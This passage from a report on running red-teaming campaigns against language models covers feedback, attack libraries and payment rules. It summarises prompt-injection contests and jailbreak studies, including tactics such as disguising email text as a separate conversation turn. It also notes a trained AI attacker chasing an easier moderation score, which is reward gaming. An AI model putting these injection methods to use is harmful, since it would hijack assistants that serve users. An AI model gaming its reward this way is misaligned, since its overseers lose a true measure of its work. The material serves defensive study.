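People also have reasons to attack that no score measures. The Korean participants in the study by Kim and colleagues found the work stressful, but many gained a sense of agency from protecting their own community. People with that motive might keep looking for a subtle form of prejudice after an easier attack has worked. They might also stop if repeated failures make them feel that they, rather than the model, are being tested. An AI attacker does not stop for that reason.

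### Delaying scores

The buyer could hold back verdicts and scores until attackers have tried several tactics, for instance until the end of each day or after ten conversations. Attackers then have time to improve a new tactic before a bad score makes them abandon it, and the scores are more reliable because they cover more attempts. Delay helps only partly, because attackers still see the target's replies and will guess which attacks succeeded.

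The main drawback of delaying feedback is slower learning. In Gross's contests, designers with a poor first entry were about half as likely to improve when they had not seen its rating. Without feedback, a red-teamer who has misunderstood the rule could waste a whole day. To avoid this, reviewers can give immediate feedback on a few practice attacks, or on whether a reply counts as a violation, and delay only the comparison between tactics.

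Telling attackers nothing about their success can also reduce their effort. The American Marketing Association's *3 strategies to make innovation tournaments more successful* (2019) reports a survey of innovation executives at 1,519 firms, about a third of which had run an online innovation contest. The survey found that the quality of ideas depended more on how often participants returned to view and revise their ideas than on the number of participants or ideas. Although this was not an experiment, it suggests that a buyer should watch for attackers who have stopped revising their failed attacks, as well as those who have left.

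### Keeping scores private

Private scores let attackers learn from their own work without seeing how far behind the others they are. They also prevent a leaderboard from drawing everyone to the leader's tactic. Gross's simulation supports private scores, and adopting them is probably the easiest change to make. Whether to hide the attacks themselves is a separate decision. *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments* (Wooten and Ulrich) found that quality varied more when contestants could not see each other's entries.

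Keeping results private does not stop attackers from repeating their own successes, as Bayus observed individuals doing at Dell. It can also leave several people spending days on the same tactic without knowing it. Some attackers enjoy competing and may lose interest without a ranking. The buyer could give them a broad band, such as "top third", which reveals less than a ranking about the gap to the leader.

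### Reporting how common a tactic is

A success report can include how many similar attacks the buyer already has. For example:

> This attack worked. About 60% of the successful attacks in this campaign use the same method. None of the successful attacks so far involve long documents.

The attacker learns from this message that the method works and that another copy is worth little. None of the contest studies tested such a message, so its effect on people is uncertain. It should at least remove one reason to repeat an attack, the belief that the buyer wants more of whatever just succeeded.

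Someone has to label attacks quickly enough to keep the figures current, and mistakes could steer people away from a new tactic that resembles an old one. Attackers may also respond by changing only the setting of an attack, as the AI attacker did when it turned novels into documentaries. A public list of common tactics could teach them to people who had not thought of them, but showing each attacker figures only for methods they have already used avoids this. If a hundred people read the last sentence of the sample message, they may all start writing long documents, so the buyer could name a different gap to each person. Paying extra for rare tactics would strengthen the message, but it would also make every labelling mistake more serious.

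### Updating the target

The company could instead train the target, or add a filter, so that the most common tactic stops working. Attackers would then learn from the target's replies, without being told, that they need a different tactic. In the worked example, cutting the best tactic's success rate from 40% to 5% would leave each of the other nine tactics three times as successful as that one.

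Tava's experiment shows that weak updates to the target can fail to keep attacks varied. The target trained after every round, yet the share of training attacks that succeeded against its latest version rose from about 4% to 40%, and variety still fell. The updates had not made the attacker's favourite tactics useless, so it kept using them. A company should test whether a repair stops reworded versions of the tactic before sending attackers back in, because otherwise they may mostly produce paraphrases of it.

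Updates take time and engineering work, and they can make the target refuse harmless requests. In Tava's experiment such refusals rose by at most 3.6 percentage points, measured on only 56 test prompts. Updates also make success rates hard to compare, since an attacker whose rate falls from 30% to 10% after an update may have become more skilful. Attackers who don't know about the update could conclude that they are getting worse and give up, so the company should announce each update and start a new score from that date.

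### Choosing how much feedback to give

The right amount of feedback depends on the campaign. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Feedback in Ideation Contests* concludes that a sponsor should give more feedback when the reward is larger, the contest is longer and the participants are more expert, and less when there are many participants. Data from Zhubajie, a Chinese contest platform, were consistent with this. The result is about participants' effort rather than the variety of their ideas, so it is only a starting point for red-teaming.

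It seems sensible to start by giving a small team of specialists looking for unknown weaknesses private scores and detailed comments on what counts as a violation, then add reports on common tactics after the first round. A large crowd of beginners needs quick verdicts early on more than it needs a leaderboard. If the buyer only wants to know how often known attacks still work, it can announce the best tactic at once, because repetition is then part of the test.

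## Sharing earlier attacks among attackers

A buyer who keeps scores private still has to decide whether attackers may read one another's attacks. Sharing saves attackers from rediscovering what a colleague already knows, but it may also lead them all to work on that colleague's idea. None of the studies below compared red-teamers who had an attack library with those who did not. The evidence comes from interviews with attackers, two large public contests, and experiments on other kinds of problems.

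### How attacks circulate

The first attacks on ChatGPT spread mostly through social media. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). A few "super users" had posted so many examples that their accounts and collections became public resources for both model developers and hobbyists. One interviewee estimated the active community at about a dozen people on Twitter, who met in group chats and kept reworking the same ideas. Others swapped attacks on Reddit, Discord and Slack, including an invitation-only Slack for professional red-teamers from different employers.

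Professional red-teamers drew on the same sources as other attackers. A member of one company's red team said the team first used methods from academic research, but for its next systems it started again and did what "literally every Twitter user" was doing. A buyer who hires two separate teams may therefore get attacks that both teams took from the same source.

Someone who compiles a popular collection of attacks can also shape what others try, even without inventing any, by choosing which attacks readers see first. One interviewee had written a post collecting examples of attacks, and was anxious to explain that most of them came from other people.

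Despite all this copying, people described a variety of methods, which Inie and colleagues sorted into 12 strategies and about 35 techniques, ranging from computer code to persuasion and fiction. The researchers did not count how often people used each one, so a few could still have dominated. They also found interviewees partly by asking earlier ones for names, which probably made the community look more closely connected than it was.

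Vendors can carry tactics from one client to the next. In 2024 Scale AI published a list of seven tactics that its red-teamers had developed over dozens of commercial projects. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues report how experienced red-teamers from the company attacked four defended models. For each successful attack, the red-teamer named one main tactic from the list. Applying the formula for the effective number of tactics to the paper's tactic counts gives 4.9, 5.3, 3.9 and 4.1 for the four defences, out of a possible seven.

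So red-teamers who share a list can still produce fairly varied attacks. But the counts cover only successful attacks, and red-teamers had to fit any new tactic into one of the seven categories. Variety also depended on the target. Against the defence with the lowest figure, 111 of the 211 successful attacks used the same tactic, probably because it worked so well there. A client who wants new attacks should ask whether the vendor's staff will work from an in-house list, and what is on it.

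Public collections have become very large. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets into one collection of 444,498 distinct prompt-injection instructions, which anyone may reuse. The collection is less useful than its size suggests, because it includes every distinct submission to some contests, and in two of them only about 2% of these succeeded. An attacker who browses it without checking the success labels will mostly read failures.

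### Reuse in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues ran their contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The simulation template that worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios came from one person, so it shows how widely one attacker can apply their own idea and isn't evidence that attackers copied each other.

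Only one of the reusable templates had several authors, with nine people contributing its 19 attacks. They may have seen the same example, or each may have already known the technique. Dziemian and colleagues think prior knowledge may explain the templates in general.

Participants could move freely between scenarios and between models, whose names the organisers had hidden. The researchers warn that people could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, which comes from replaying 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus.

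Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit more basic weaknesses, which many models share. That is plausible, but an attacker may also have developed a tactic on three easier models before trying it on Opus. The tactic would then work on those three because it was developed on them, so its success there would not be a separate finding. An attack library could help settle this by recording which models each attack's author had already tried, and in what order.

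The replay also shows how a library can fill up with attacks on models that are easy to beat. The researchers kept at most nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, yet the collection contained 344 against the most vulnerable model and only 44 against Opus. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Listing how often each attack works in, say, ten repetitions would help readers, who might otherwise abandon a good tactic after one failure or waste time on one that succeeded by luck.

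Most of a library built from this contest would also be the work of relatively few people. The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of the activity.

### What changed between the phases of LLMail-Inject

A second contest tried to stop reuse directly. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 people attacked an AI email assistant by sending it messages. An attacker won a level if the assistant read the message and then sent an email its user had not asked for, and no defence detected the attack. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the second, with stronger defences, ran in March and April 2025.

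Participants reused their own work heavily, and their 461,640 submissions contained only 208,095 distinct prompts. Many sent the same email to several levels, and repeating a prompt could also help because one of the two target models responded unpredictably. One top team had a language model reword an email whose structure already worked, and about one in every 10 to 15 versions succeeded. Another team wrote that relying on its best prompts "sometimes limited exploration of alternative strategies". This is one team's opinion of its own work, but such direct testimony from red-teamers about the problem is rare.

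For the second phase, the organisers added a blocklist of successful attacks from the first. A simple blocklist would miss paraphrases, so they had a language model reword each blocked sentence several times and measured how far each paraphrase lay from the original, using embeddings. The largest of these distances became that sentence's threshold:

threshold(s) = largest distance between s and its paraphrases

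The system blocked a new sentence if it was within a threshold distance of any already blocked sentence. Each blocked sentence had its own threshold because some sentences can be reworded more than others without losing their meaning. The method catches the kind of paraphrase that the language model writes, but it may miss an attack that a person rewords differently.

In the second phase, nobody beat the stronger target model, GPT-4o-mini, when all the defences were active. But the organisers had also updated the detectors, rewritten the assistant's instructions and removed special formatting markers from emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell how much each change contributed.

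The attacks did become harder to recognise from their text, though not harder to detect by every method. An early text classifier caught 60% of the first phase's attacks that triggered the email tool, but only 43% of the second phase's. All three versions of another detector, which examines the model's internal activity, caught a larger share of the later attacks.

It is less clear that attackers found new tactics. The organisers published accounts from three leading teams in the first phase and two in the second. All three first-phase teams had used formatting that made part of an email look like a separate turn in the assistant's conversation. Both second-phase teams did something similar with different markup. One of the second-phase teams had missed the first phase and studied published attacks instead, so it may have learned the tactic from those. Five accounts are too few to settle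 the matter, but they suggest that attackers mostly responded to blocked wording by rewording the same tactic.

Exact repetition did not fall either. Distinct prompts made up 46% of submissions in the first phase and 42% in the second. The blocklist covered only successful attacks from the first phase, so it did not stop people from repeating their new ones.

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that their collection is diverse because so many people contributed. They sorted the prompts into 500 clusters, and the 20 largest held between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each. However, the software compared the words in the prompts, so it could spread a single tactic over dozens of clusters.

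### When sharing helps and when it ends the search

Studies of other problems explain more clearly what sharing does. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) used a computer simulation of people working on the same complex problem. Each simulated person copied a more successful neighbour if there was one, and otherwise tried a small change to their own solution. Groups did better at first when good solutions spread quickly, but better in the long run when they spread slowly, because members kept different solutions for longer and some of these led to something better.

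For example, suppose each of ten attackers in a campaign has a 5% chance per day of finding an excellent new tactic while looking for one. If all ten look for five days, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the buyer instead circulates a fairly good tactic on the first morning and eight people switch to it, only two are still looking, and the chance drops to 40%. The team will probably report more successes that week, and nobody will notice if it missed an excellent tactic.

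In their 2015 paper, *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani tested openness in a programming contest on a computational biology problem. Some contestants could see and reuse others' solutions during the contest, while others could see them only after it ended. Early disclosure efficiently steered people towards improving existing approaches, but it also weakened their incentive to take part and narrowed the range of approaches they tried.

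Sharing ideas can narrow a search even when nobody is competing. In *Collaborative Fixation* (2011), Kohn and Smith had people brainstorm by computer. Groups who exchanged ideas came up with fewer of them, in fewer categories, than the same number of people who worked separately and had their lists combined afterwards. Examples can cause similar fixation in individuals.

In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Bernstein, Shore and Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of points. Some people never saw their partners' routes, some saw them in every round, and some saw them only every few rounds. Constant contact improved the average route but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with occasional contact had an average about as good as those with constant contact, and they found the best route about as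 often as groups with no contact.

Red-teaming differs from these problems because a company that wants to repair its model needs to find many different weaknesses. Once someone has found the shortest route, the other routes are worthless, but the fifth-best attack tactic may be nearly as valuable to the company as the best. Losing variety should therefore matter more in red-teaming than in these experiments.

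On the other hand, sharing can be very useful when an attack needs several parts, because people who combine partial solutions can create attacks that none of them would have written alone. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, fewer than 1% of submissions passed every stage. About 19% of the emails that a defence detected had got the assistant to use its email tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Some people apparently knew how to persuade the assistant and others knew how to avoid detection, so a team that combined these skills might have solved more levels.

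### AI suggestions as a shared source

An AI assistant can have the same effect as a library of attacks, even though it doesn't look like one. If a hundred attackers ask the same assistant for ideas, they all draw on one model and on whatever attacks its developers gave it.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that rewrites a test request as a given persona might put it, then suggests further changes. The red-teamer writes the persona, a short description of an imagined attacker or user. Eleven industry practitioners did a short session without help and another with a fixed menu of harms and attack styles, then tried the assistant for about half an hour.

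Several practitioners valued the assistant's suggestions most when their own ideas had begun to repeat. They often used a suggestion as the starting point for a different attack, which adds variety. One practitioner received a suggestion about a persona's technical skill and instead built an attack around a professional in a hurry. Another began adding the assistant's favoured framing to their own attacks after two rounds, which could reduce variety if many people did the same.

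Deng and colleagues did not measure how similar the eleven participants' attacks were. Everyone also used the three methods in the same order, so practice may explain some of the apparent benefit. Three participants suggested adding real cases that their company's own team had collected, which would let people consult the attack library through the assistant.

The automated tests in the same paper are more informative about variety. An AI attacker rewrote up to 150 harmful requests with no persona, one fixed persona, or new personas that it generated as it went. The diversity score is 1 minus a version of Self-BLEU that counts shared single words, so it measures differences in wording. The figures are averages over six target models.

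| Persona | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.63 |
| Newly generated red-teamers | 22% | 0.63 |
| Newly generated ordinary users | 16% | 0.67 |

Three of the four fixed personas made the attacks less varied, although two of these three also made them more successful. Generating new personas increased both variety and success. An assistant may therefore narrow the range of attacks in a campaign if it offers everyone the same character or framing, and might widen it by giving each attacker different material. No human wrote these attacks, so this is only a reasonable guess about people.

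A controlled study of writers supports the concern. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could request one or several ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writer was otherwise not very creative. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote unaided.

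The pattern still seems likely to carry over to beginners, who have the most to gain from suggestions and the fewest ideas of their own, though refusals from the target might push attackers away from the assistant's usual ideas.

A buyer also should not count on an assistant built on old attacks to find new families of technique, because it draws on what people have already done. It is still an inexpensive way to get more out of a library of attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read successful attacks from their second phase, ten at a time, and summarise them as 12 families of technique. The model then wrote 500 new attacks from that summary, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, without being adjusted for either target.

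The precautions for seed examples also apply here. People can write their own attacks before they open the assistant, and each person's assistant can draw on a different set of earlier attacks. The buyer should also log the assistant's suggestions, because without the logs nobody can tell later whether thirty people came up with similar attacks independently or followed the same suggestion.

### Choosing what to share and when

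Having red-teamers work alone first costs little and suits almost any campaign. Scale AI's red-teamers had up to 30 minutes for each harmful request and no information about colleagues' attempts. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. The buyer can then leave whatever people try unprompted out of the library, as with seed examples. But working alone does not make people fully independent. Li and colleagues had trained all their red-teamers in the same way, and professional attackers often read the same public collections. A short questionnaire about which collections and chat groups each person uses would show how much they have in common.

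After that, the buyer can release attacks at fixed times instead of running an open chat channel. The route-finding experiment suggests alternating between separate work and contact. In a three-week campaign, attackers might work alone for the first week, spend a day reading a selection of attacks, and then work alone again. A permanent channel has no such breaks, and its most active members will decide what the group works on.

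Attacks become less useful if they are shared late, because they go out of date. Some of the people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed saw companies block approaches from one week to the next, and specific techniques went out of date faster than the general strategies behind them. A library that opens a month late may contain few attacks that still work. Attackers can still learn strategies from it, so each entry should explain why the attack succeeded as well as record its text. The delay should apply only to other attackers, since the company's own engineers need to hear about a serious weakness at once.

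The buyer can also limit copying by splitting attackers into separate groups. Suppose forty attackers share one channel and all settle on a single tactic. If the buyer divides them into four groups that cannot see each other's work, each group may still settle on one tactic, but it may differ from group to group. With ten equally likely tactics, the four groups would settle on 3.4 different tactics on average. If the buyer assigns attackers to groups at random, it can also measure the effect of sharing by giving only two of the groups a library. Separation works less well if members of different groups already talk to each other elsewhere.

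Some information helps people avoid duplication without giving them anything to copy. LLMail-Inject had a public page that listed how many teams had solved each level. At one point it showed 23 solutions for one of the easier levels and none for the hardest. Participants could see where work remained, but not how anyone had succeeded. A company can make a similar coverage map of tactics. Damianakis and Psounis offer a possible basis for one, because they classify attacks by the part of the message that the attacker manipulates and ignore the topic, the goal and the route by which the text arrives. With invented numbers, a map of that kind could look like this:

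| What the attack manipulates | People who have tried it | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instruction seems to come from | 34 | 2,100 |
| The reason to comply | 31 | 1,450 |
| The situation or the model's role | 28 | 1,300 |
| The wording of the instruction itself | 12 | 300 |
| How easily a filter can read it | 9 | 210 |
| The form of the reply | 6 | 90 |

The map deliberately leaves out success rates, because they would draw people to the most successful row. It has no row for a tactic nobody has thought of, and its broad rows hide differences between attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found that attacks usually combine several techniques from only a few mechanisms, so an attack may belong in two or three rows. Reviewers would have to label attacks while the campaign is running. Software can do part of this, but not accurately enough to use without human checks. When the researchers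 told an embedding model to represent how an attack was built, its groupings agreed with their classification about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

The bluntest rule is a list of attacks that no longer earn money. It leaves attackers free to try anything else, but it works only if listed attacks really go unpaid. The second phase of LLMail-Inject suggests that listing tactics protects variety better than listing texts. However, people will disagree more about whether a given attack is on a list of tactics. An automatic filter that checks each sentence could also reject an attack that uses a new tactic because it contains one familiar line, so attackers need a way to appeal.

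Access can also depend on who is asking. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the British and American institutes the full data. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. A buyer could similarly let reviewers and engineers search the whole library but show attackers only part of it.

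### Duplicated effort and lost variety

The argument for sharing earlier attacks is that it reduces duplicated work, and a buyer can estimate how much duplication to expect. Suppose ten attackers each choose one of twenty tactics. If they chose at random, they would cover about eight. In practice, some tactics are much more popular than others. If each attacker has a 50% chance of choosing role-play and otherwise picks at random from the remaining nineteen, the group will cover only about 5.4 tactics, and about five people will be working on role-play. Assigning each person a different tactic would raise coverage to ten without sharing any attacks.

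Working in isolation does not guarantee variety, because red-teamers who cannot see each other's attacks may still start from the same ideas. A coverage map or a set of assignments addresses this problem directly. A library of complete attacks helps only if readers use it to see what to avoid, and the brainstorming research suggests that many would imitate the attacks instead.

Some duplication is also worth accepting, because independent discoveries of the same weakness help the company decide what to repair first. The company loses this information once attackers can read each other's work, because nobody can then distinguish an independent discovery from a copy.

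Duplicated work may not cost much. At the $70 to $84 an hour in Mercor's advertisement, 40 hours cost about $3,000. That is reasonable if the work finds another kind of weakness in a widely used model, but not if it only produces more of the same role-play. A buyer could set a limit in advance, for example by opening part of the library once three people have separately found the same tactic. A fourth discovery would add little, because the company already knows by then that the weakness is easy to find.

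How freely to share earlier attacks depends on the campaign's purpose. Engineers who want to check a repair should give attackers the full library on the first day, so that they can try everything that has worked before. If the aim is to find unknown weaknesses, it makes more sense to have attackers start alone with a coverage map, and to share complete attacks only with those who are stuck or need a missing part for their own attack.

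## Paying for new attacks

Telling attackers that a copy of an earlier attack is worth little will not change much if the copy still pays well. None of the studies below compared payment rules for human red-teamers. The evidence comes from people who looked for errors in older classifiers, from two red-teaming contests, from a laboratory experiment on business decisions, and from AI attackers in training.

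### Why a piece rate favours reuse

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker has a template that takes 5 minutes to adapt and works half the time. A new attack takes 40 minutes and works 15% of the time. The buyer pays w for each success, so an hour of work earns

reuse: 12 attempts × 0.5 × w = 6w

new attacks: 1.5 attempts × 0.15 × w = 0.225w

When the buyer pays only for successful attacks, a red-teamer earns almost 27 times as much in the same time by reusing an attack as by writing a new one. If the buyer paid for every attempt, as Anthropic did in 2022, reuse would earn only eight times as much, because its only advantage would be speed. Paying only for success therefore favors reuse more, even though it seems like the stricter rule.

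The buyer could add a bonus b for each new success. New attacks then pay as well as reuse when

0.225 × (w + b) = 6w

which gives a bonus of about 25.7w. If repeats earn only 0.1w, reuse brings in 0.6w an hour and the bonus falls to about 1.7w.

Cutting the pay for repeats makes reuse and new attacks pay equally, but it does so by making both badly paid. With w at $5, reuse earns $30 an hour under the first rule. Under the second, reuse and new attacks both earn $3 an hour, and most attackers would leave. To earn $30 an hour from new attacks alone, an attacker needs about $133 per success, however little repeats pay. A low rate for repeats reduces what the buyer spends on copies, but new attacks remain expensive.

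The bonus also depends on how well the target resists. If new attacks work 5% of the time instead of 15%, the bonus has to be 79w when repeats earn full pay, or 7w when they earn a tenth. A buyer can't know the success rate in advance, so it makes sense to time a few attackers in a pilot before setting prices.

A plain piece rate rewards an attacker for finding a first template, which takes about four and a half hours on average in this example. After that, reusing the template remains the better choice until its success rate drops below about 2%. If repeats earn 0.1w, the attacker does better to look for a new one once the rate drops below about 19%, even without a bonus.

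*Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* (Steele, 2015) describes Cornell University research on the same problem in other settings. Crowdworkers may spend all their time on familiar tasks with small but reliable rewards and ignore untried ones that would interest the researchers more.

### Beat the Machine

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes the best-known attempt to pay people for finding unexpected errors. It was a game for testing software that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Mechanical Turk workers submitted pages that they thought the software would misjudge. They earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error, so their pay depended almost entirely on finding errors.

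The first version worked poorly because workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for other people to check their pages, and could not tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then showed the software's classification at once and awarded provisional points, which became cash after a human check. After this change, workers mostly sent harmless pages that the software had wrongly flagged as hate speech, because those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the software was wrong.

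The researchers responded by splitting the task in two, one for missed hate speech and one for false alarms, which let them reject irrelevant pages immediately. They also tied the bonus to the software's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents for a page that the software had misclassified with near certainty, and less if its confidence was lower.

For hate speech, the software misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample that deliberately included many uncertain cases. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the software had classified the page as harmless with complete confidence. The errors had enough in common for a second model to learn to recognise them.

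These percentages measure how often a checked page turned out to be an error, and they leave out the time workers spent searching. Attenberg and colleagues also did not compare the final version with one that paid a flat bonus, so the results don't show how much the payment rule contributed.

A bonus for serious errors does not necessarily reward new ones. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, reported that workers who found a weakness kept probing it, for instance by submitting pornography in different languages. An earlier project had asked workers to find example pages. With no reward for new content, they submitted pages that increasingly resembled those already collected, and the software stopped improving.

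Ipeirotis therefore proposed three levels of reward. The highest was for a confident error that the researchers could not have predicted, the middle one for a confident error of a known kind, and the lowest for a page the software had already classified with low confidence. The talk gave no results for this rule.

A chatbot's replies don't usually come with a score for how likely they are to be safe, so the company's own test results may be the closest equivalent. A buyer could pay most for a successful attack in an area where earlier tests found no weakness, less where the weakness is known, and least where the model fails so often that anyone could find an example. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet applied incentives like those in Beat the Machine to human red-teaming of generative AI.

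### Paying only the first reporter

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. They commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw. Under that rule, repeats in the example above would earn nothing, including repeats of one's own discovery.

The rule also makes popular tactics less attractive. If five equally fast attackers are working on the same weakness, each has a one-in-five chance of the payment. A weakness that nobody else is looking for is then worth pursuing even if the chance of finding it is only a quarter as high. Attackers can make this choice only if they know roughly where the others are working, so a coverage map is useful here too.

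Deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder for a language model than for ordinary software. Two reports describe the same software bug if one repair fixes both. A model has no single faulty line, and retraining it against one role-play attack may stop some similar attacks but not others. The same test is still useful as a rough guide, with a second attack counting as a duplicate if a repair for the first also stops it. Running this test takes too long to decide payments during a campaign, so reviewers will mostly have to compare tactics.

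When duplicates earn nothing, people who discover a weakness independently go unpaid if someone else reported it even an hour earlier. The company also hears about fewer independent discoveries, since attackers have little reason to report something that probably isn't new. A small payment for the second and third independent reports would reduce both problems.

### Two contests in 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000 each for unreported weaknesses in its open model gpt-oss-20b. The rules in Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, allowed each team to submit up to five findings. Judges scored every finding from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight.

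On the novelty scale, a duplicate scores 0, a simple variation 1, and known elements combined in a new context 2. A substantially new route to harm scores 5, and a new class of weakness scores 10. An attacker who rewrites a known attack can therefore gain very little, however different the wording is.

Sculley and colleagues give no formula for combining the marks, so how much novelty matters depends on how judges combine them. If judges add the marks, a known attack with 5 for severity, 5 for breadth, 0 for novelty, 10 for reproducibility and 5 for method totals 25. It beats a new attack with marks of 5, 2, 5, 5 and 2, which totals 19. Multiplying the marks, or requiring at least 5 for novelty, would reverse the result.

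The limit of five findings discouraged teams from splitting one discovery into many. The rules also used the time of each edit to decide who had found something first, as bug bounties do. But only 207 submissions came in from 5,555 entrants, and at least 197 of those submissions won nothing. A contest like this pays almost nothing for unsuccessful work, so it suits hobbyists and people who want a reputation better than contractors who depend on the income.

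The second contest, run by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) and reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*, rewarded short prompts. It had 40 prompt-injection challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The shortest successful prompt on each challenge earned $200, but anyone who found a shorter one took the money. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (word fragments) submitted, and the seven highest scorers won between $250 and $8,000.

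The organisers wanted this rule to encourage innovation, and to some extent it could, because an elaborate story can't shrink to twenty words and a competitor eventually has to find a different method. However, most steps towards a shorter prompt are refinements, such as deleting a sentence and checking whether the attack still works. Rivals who can read the prompt they have to beat will probably start by trimming it, while those who see only its length have more reason to look for their own method.

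The points have a similar effect. Assuming scores add up across challenges, solving another challenge earns almost 5,000 points, while cutting 50 tokens from an attack earns 50. Competitors therefore have a strong reason to move on to unsolved challenges. A second, very different attack on a challenge they have already solved earns nothing unless it is shorter, although a company trying to repair its model would want both.

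Participants beat every challenge, so the prize for brevity did not stop them from succeeding. But Nasr and colleagues did not run a version without that prize, and success rates don't measure how varied the attacks were. For finding new tactics, a prize for brevity seems weaker than a prize for the first attack of each kind. It is better suited to a buyer who already has a working attack and wants to know which part of it matters.

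### Pay that tolerates early failure

New tactics often fail at first, so paying for immediate results penalizes people who try them. The economists Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso tested an alternative in a laboratory experiment published in 2013. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could either adjust a strategy they had been given or look for a better one in a different location. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of the profits from every round, and some a share of the profits from only the last ten rounds.

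People in the third group explored more and were more likely to find the better strategy. Early losses did not reduce their pay, but they still had a reason to learn. The fixed wage also protected people's pay when they failed, but it did not reward success. Ederer and Manso also found that the threat of early dismissal reduced exploration, and that a payment on dismissal weakened this effect.

An organization that hires red-teamers could copy this by paying a flat wage in the first week and adding bonuses from the second. Dropping the least successful attackers after the first week would undo much of the benefit. The lemonade stand had one best strategy, though, so the experiment shows that such pay helps individuals search, but not whether a group of people paid this way would settle on different strategies.

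Delayed bonuses also give attackers a reason to hold back new tactics. Someone who finds one on Wednesday could wait to report it until bonuses start on Monday. To prevent this, the buyer can pay the second week's rate for first-week discoveries.

### Novelty rewards for AI attackers

Researchers who train AI attackers have tried several kinds of novelty reward and measured the results. Beutel and colleagues had their attacker write a series of attacks for one goal:

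1. The attacker receives a goal and a simple example attack, and writes a first attempt.
2. It learns whether the attempt worked, then receives a request for a new and different attack.
3. The system compares the next attack with all the earlier ones in the series and finds the most similar.
4. The attacker earns more the further the new attack is from that closest match, provided that it also succeeds.

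From the second attack on, the reward is

reward = success × difference × length factor

Multiplying the scores stops the attacker from giving up on one aim to pursue another. Before the length factor, a near-copy with a success score of 0.9 and a difference score of 0.1 earns 0.09, while a new attack with a success score of 0.5 and a difference score of 0.6 earns 0.30. If the system added the scores, the totals would be 1.0 and 1.1, and the attacker would have little reason to prefer the new attack.

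The results for attempts to obtain unsafe content show what the novelty reward cost:

| Reward used in training | Attack success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Success on varied goals, close to the examples | 89% | 0.31 |
| The same, plus novelty of the whole text | 86% | 0.38 |
| The same, plus novelty of style | 79% | 0.48 |

Giving the attacker varied goals and examples increased variety more than the novelty reward did, and lowered the success rate less. The figures are averages of three training runs, which differed considerably. In a separate test on prompt injection, rewarding novelty of style did not lower the success rate (35%, against 32% without a novelty reward), but the gain in style diversity was small compared with the differences between runs.

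For unsafe content, the success score was the average of two marks, one for achieving the assigned goal and one from a general moderation tool. The attackers trained to write several attacks in a row mostly pursued the moderation mark, which was easier to get, and achieved the assigned goal only 3% of the time. Human attackers scored on an average would probably also favor the easier mark.

Zhao and colleagues changed how severity counts. Earlier attackers earned more for every increase in the harmfulness of a reply, so they returned to whatever produced the worst ones. DiveR-CT instead treats harmfulness as a threshold. Once replies are harmful enough on average, the attacker gains only by finding something new. The researchers tried three thresholds against a small, early chatbot:

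| Training | Attack success rate | Variety of wording | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| DiveR-CT, high threshold | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| DiveR-CT, medium threshold | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| DiveR-CT, low threshold | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Nearly all the variety came with the high threshold, which lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. The low threshold lowered it by another 38 points and added very little variety. A buyer who sets a minimum severity may therefore not need to set it low to get varied attacks, though the measures of variety cover wording and meaning and may capture little about tactics.

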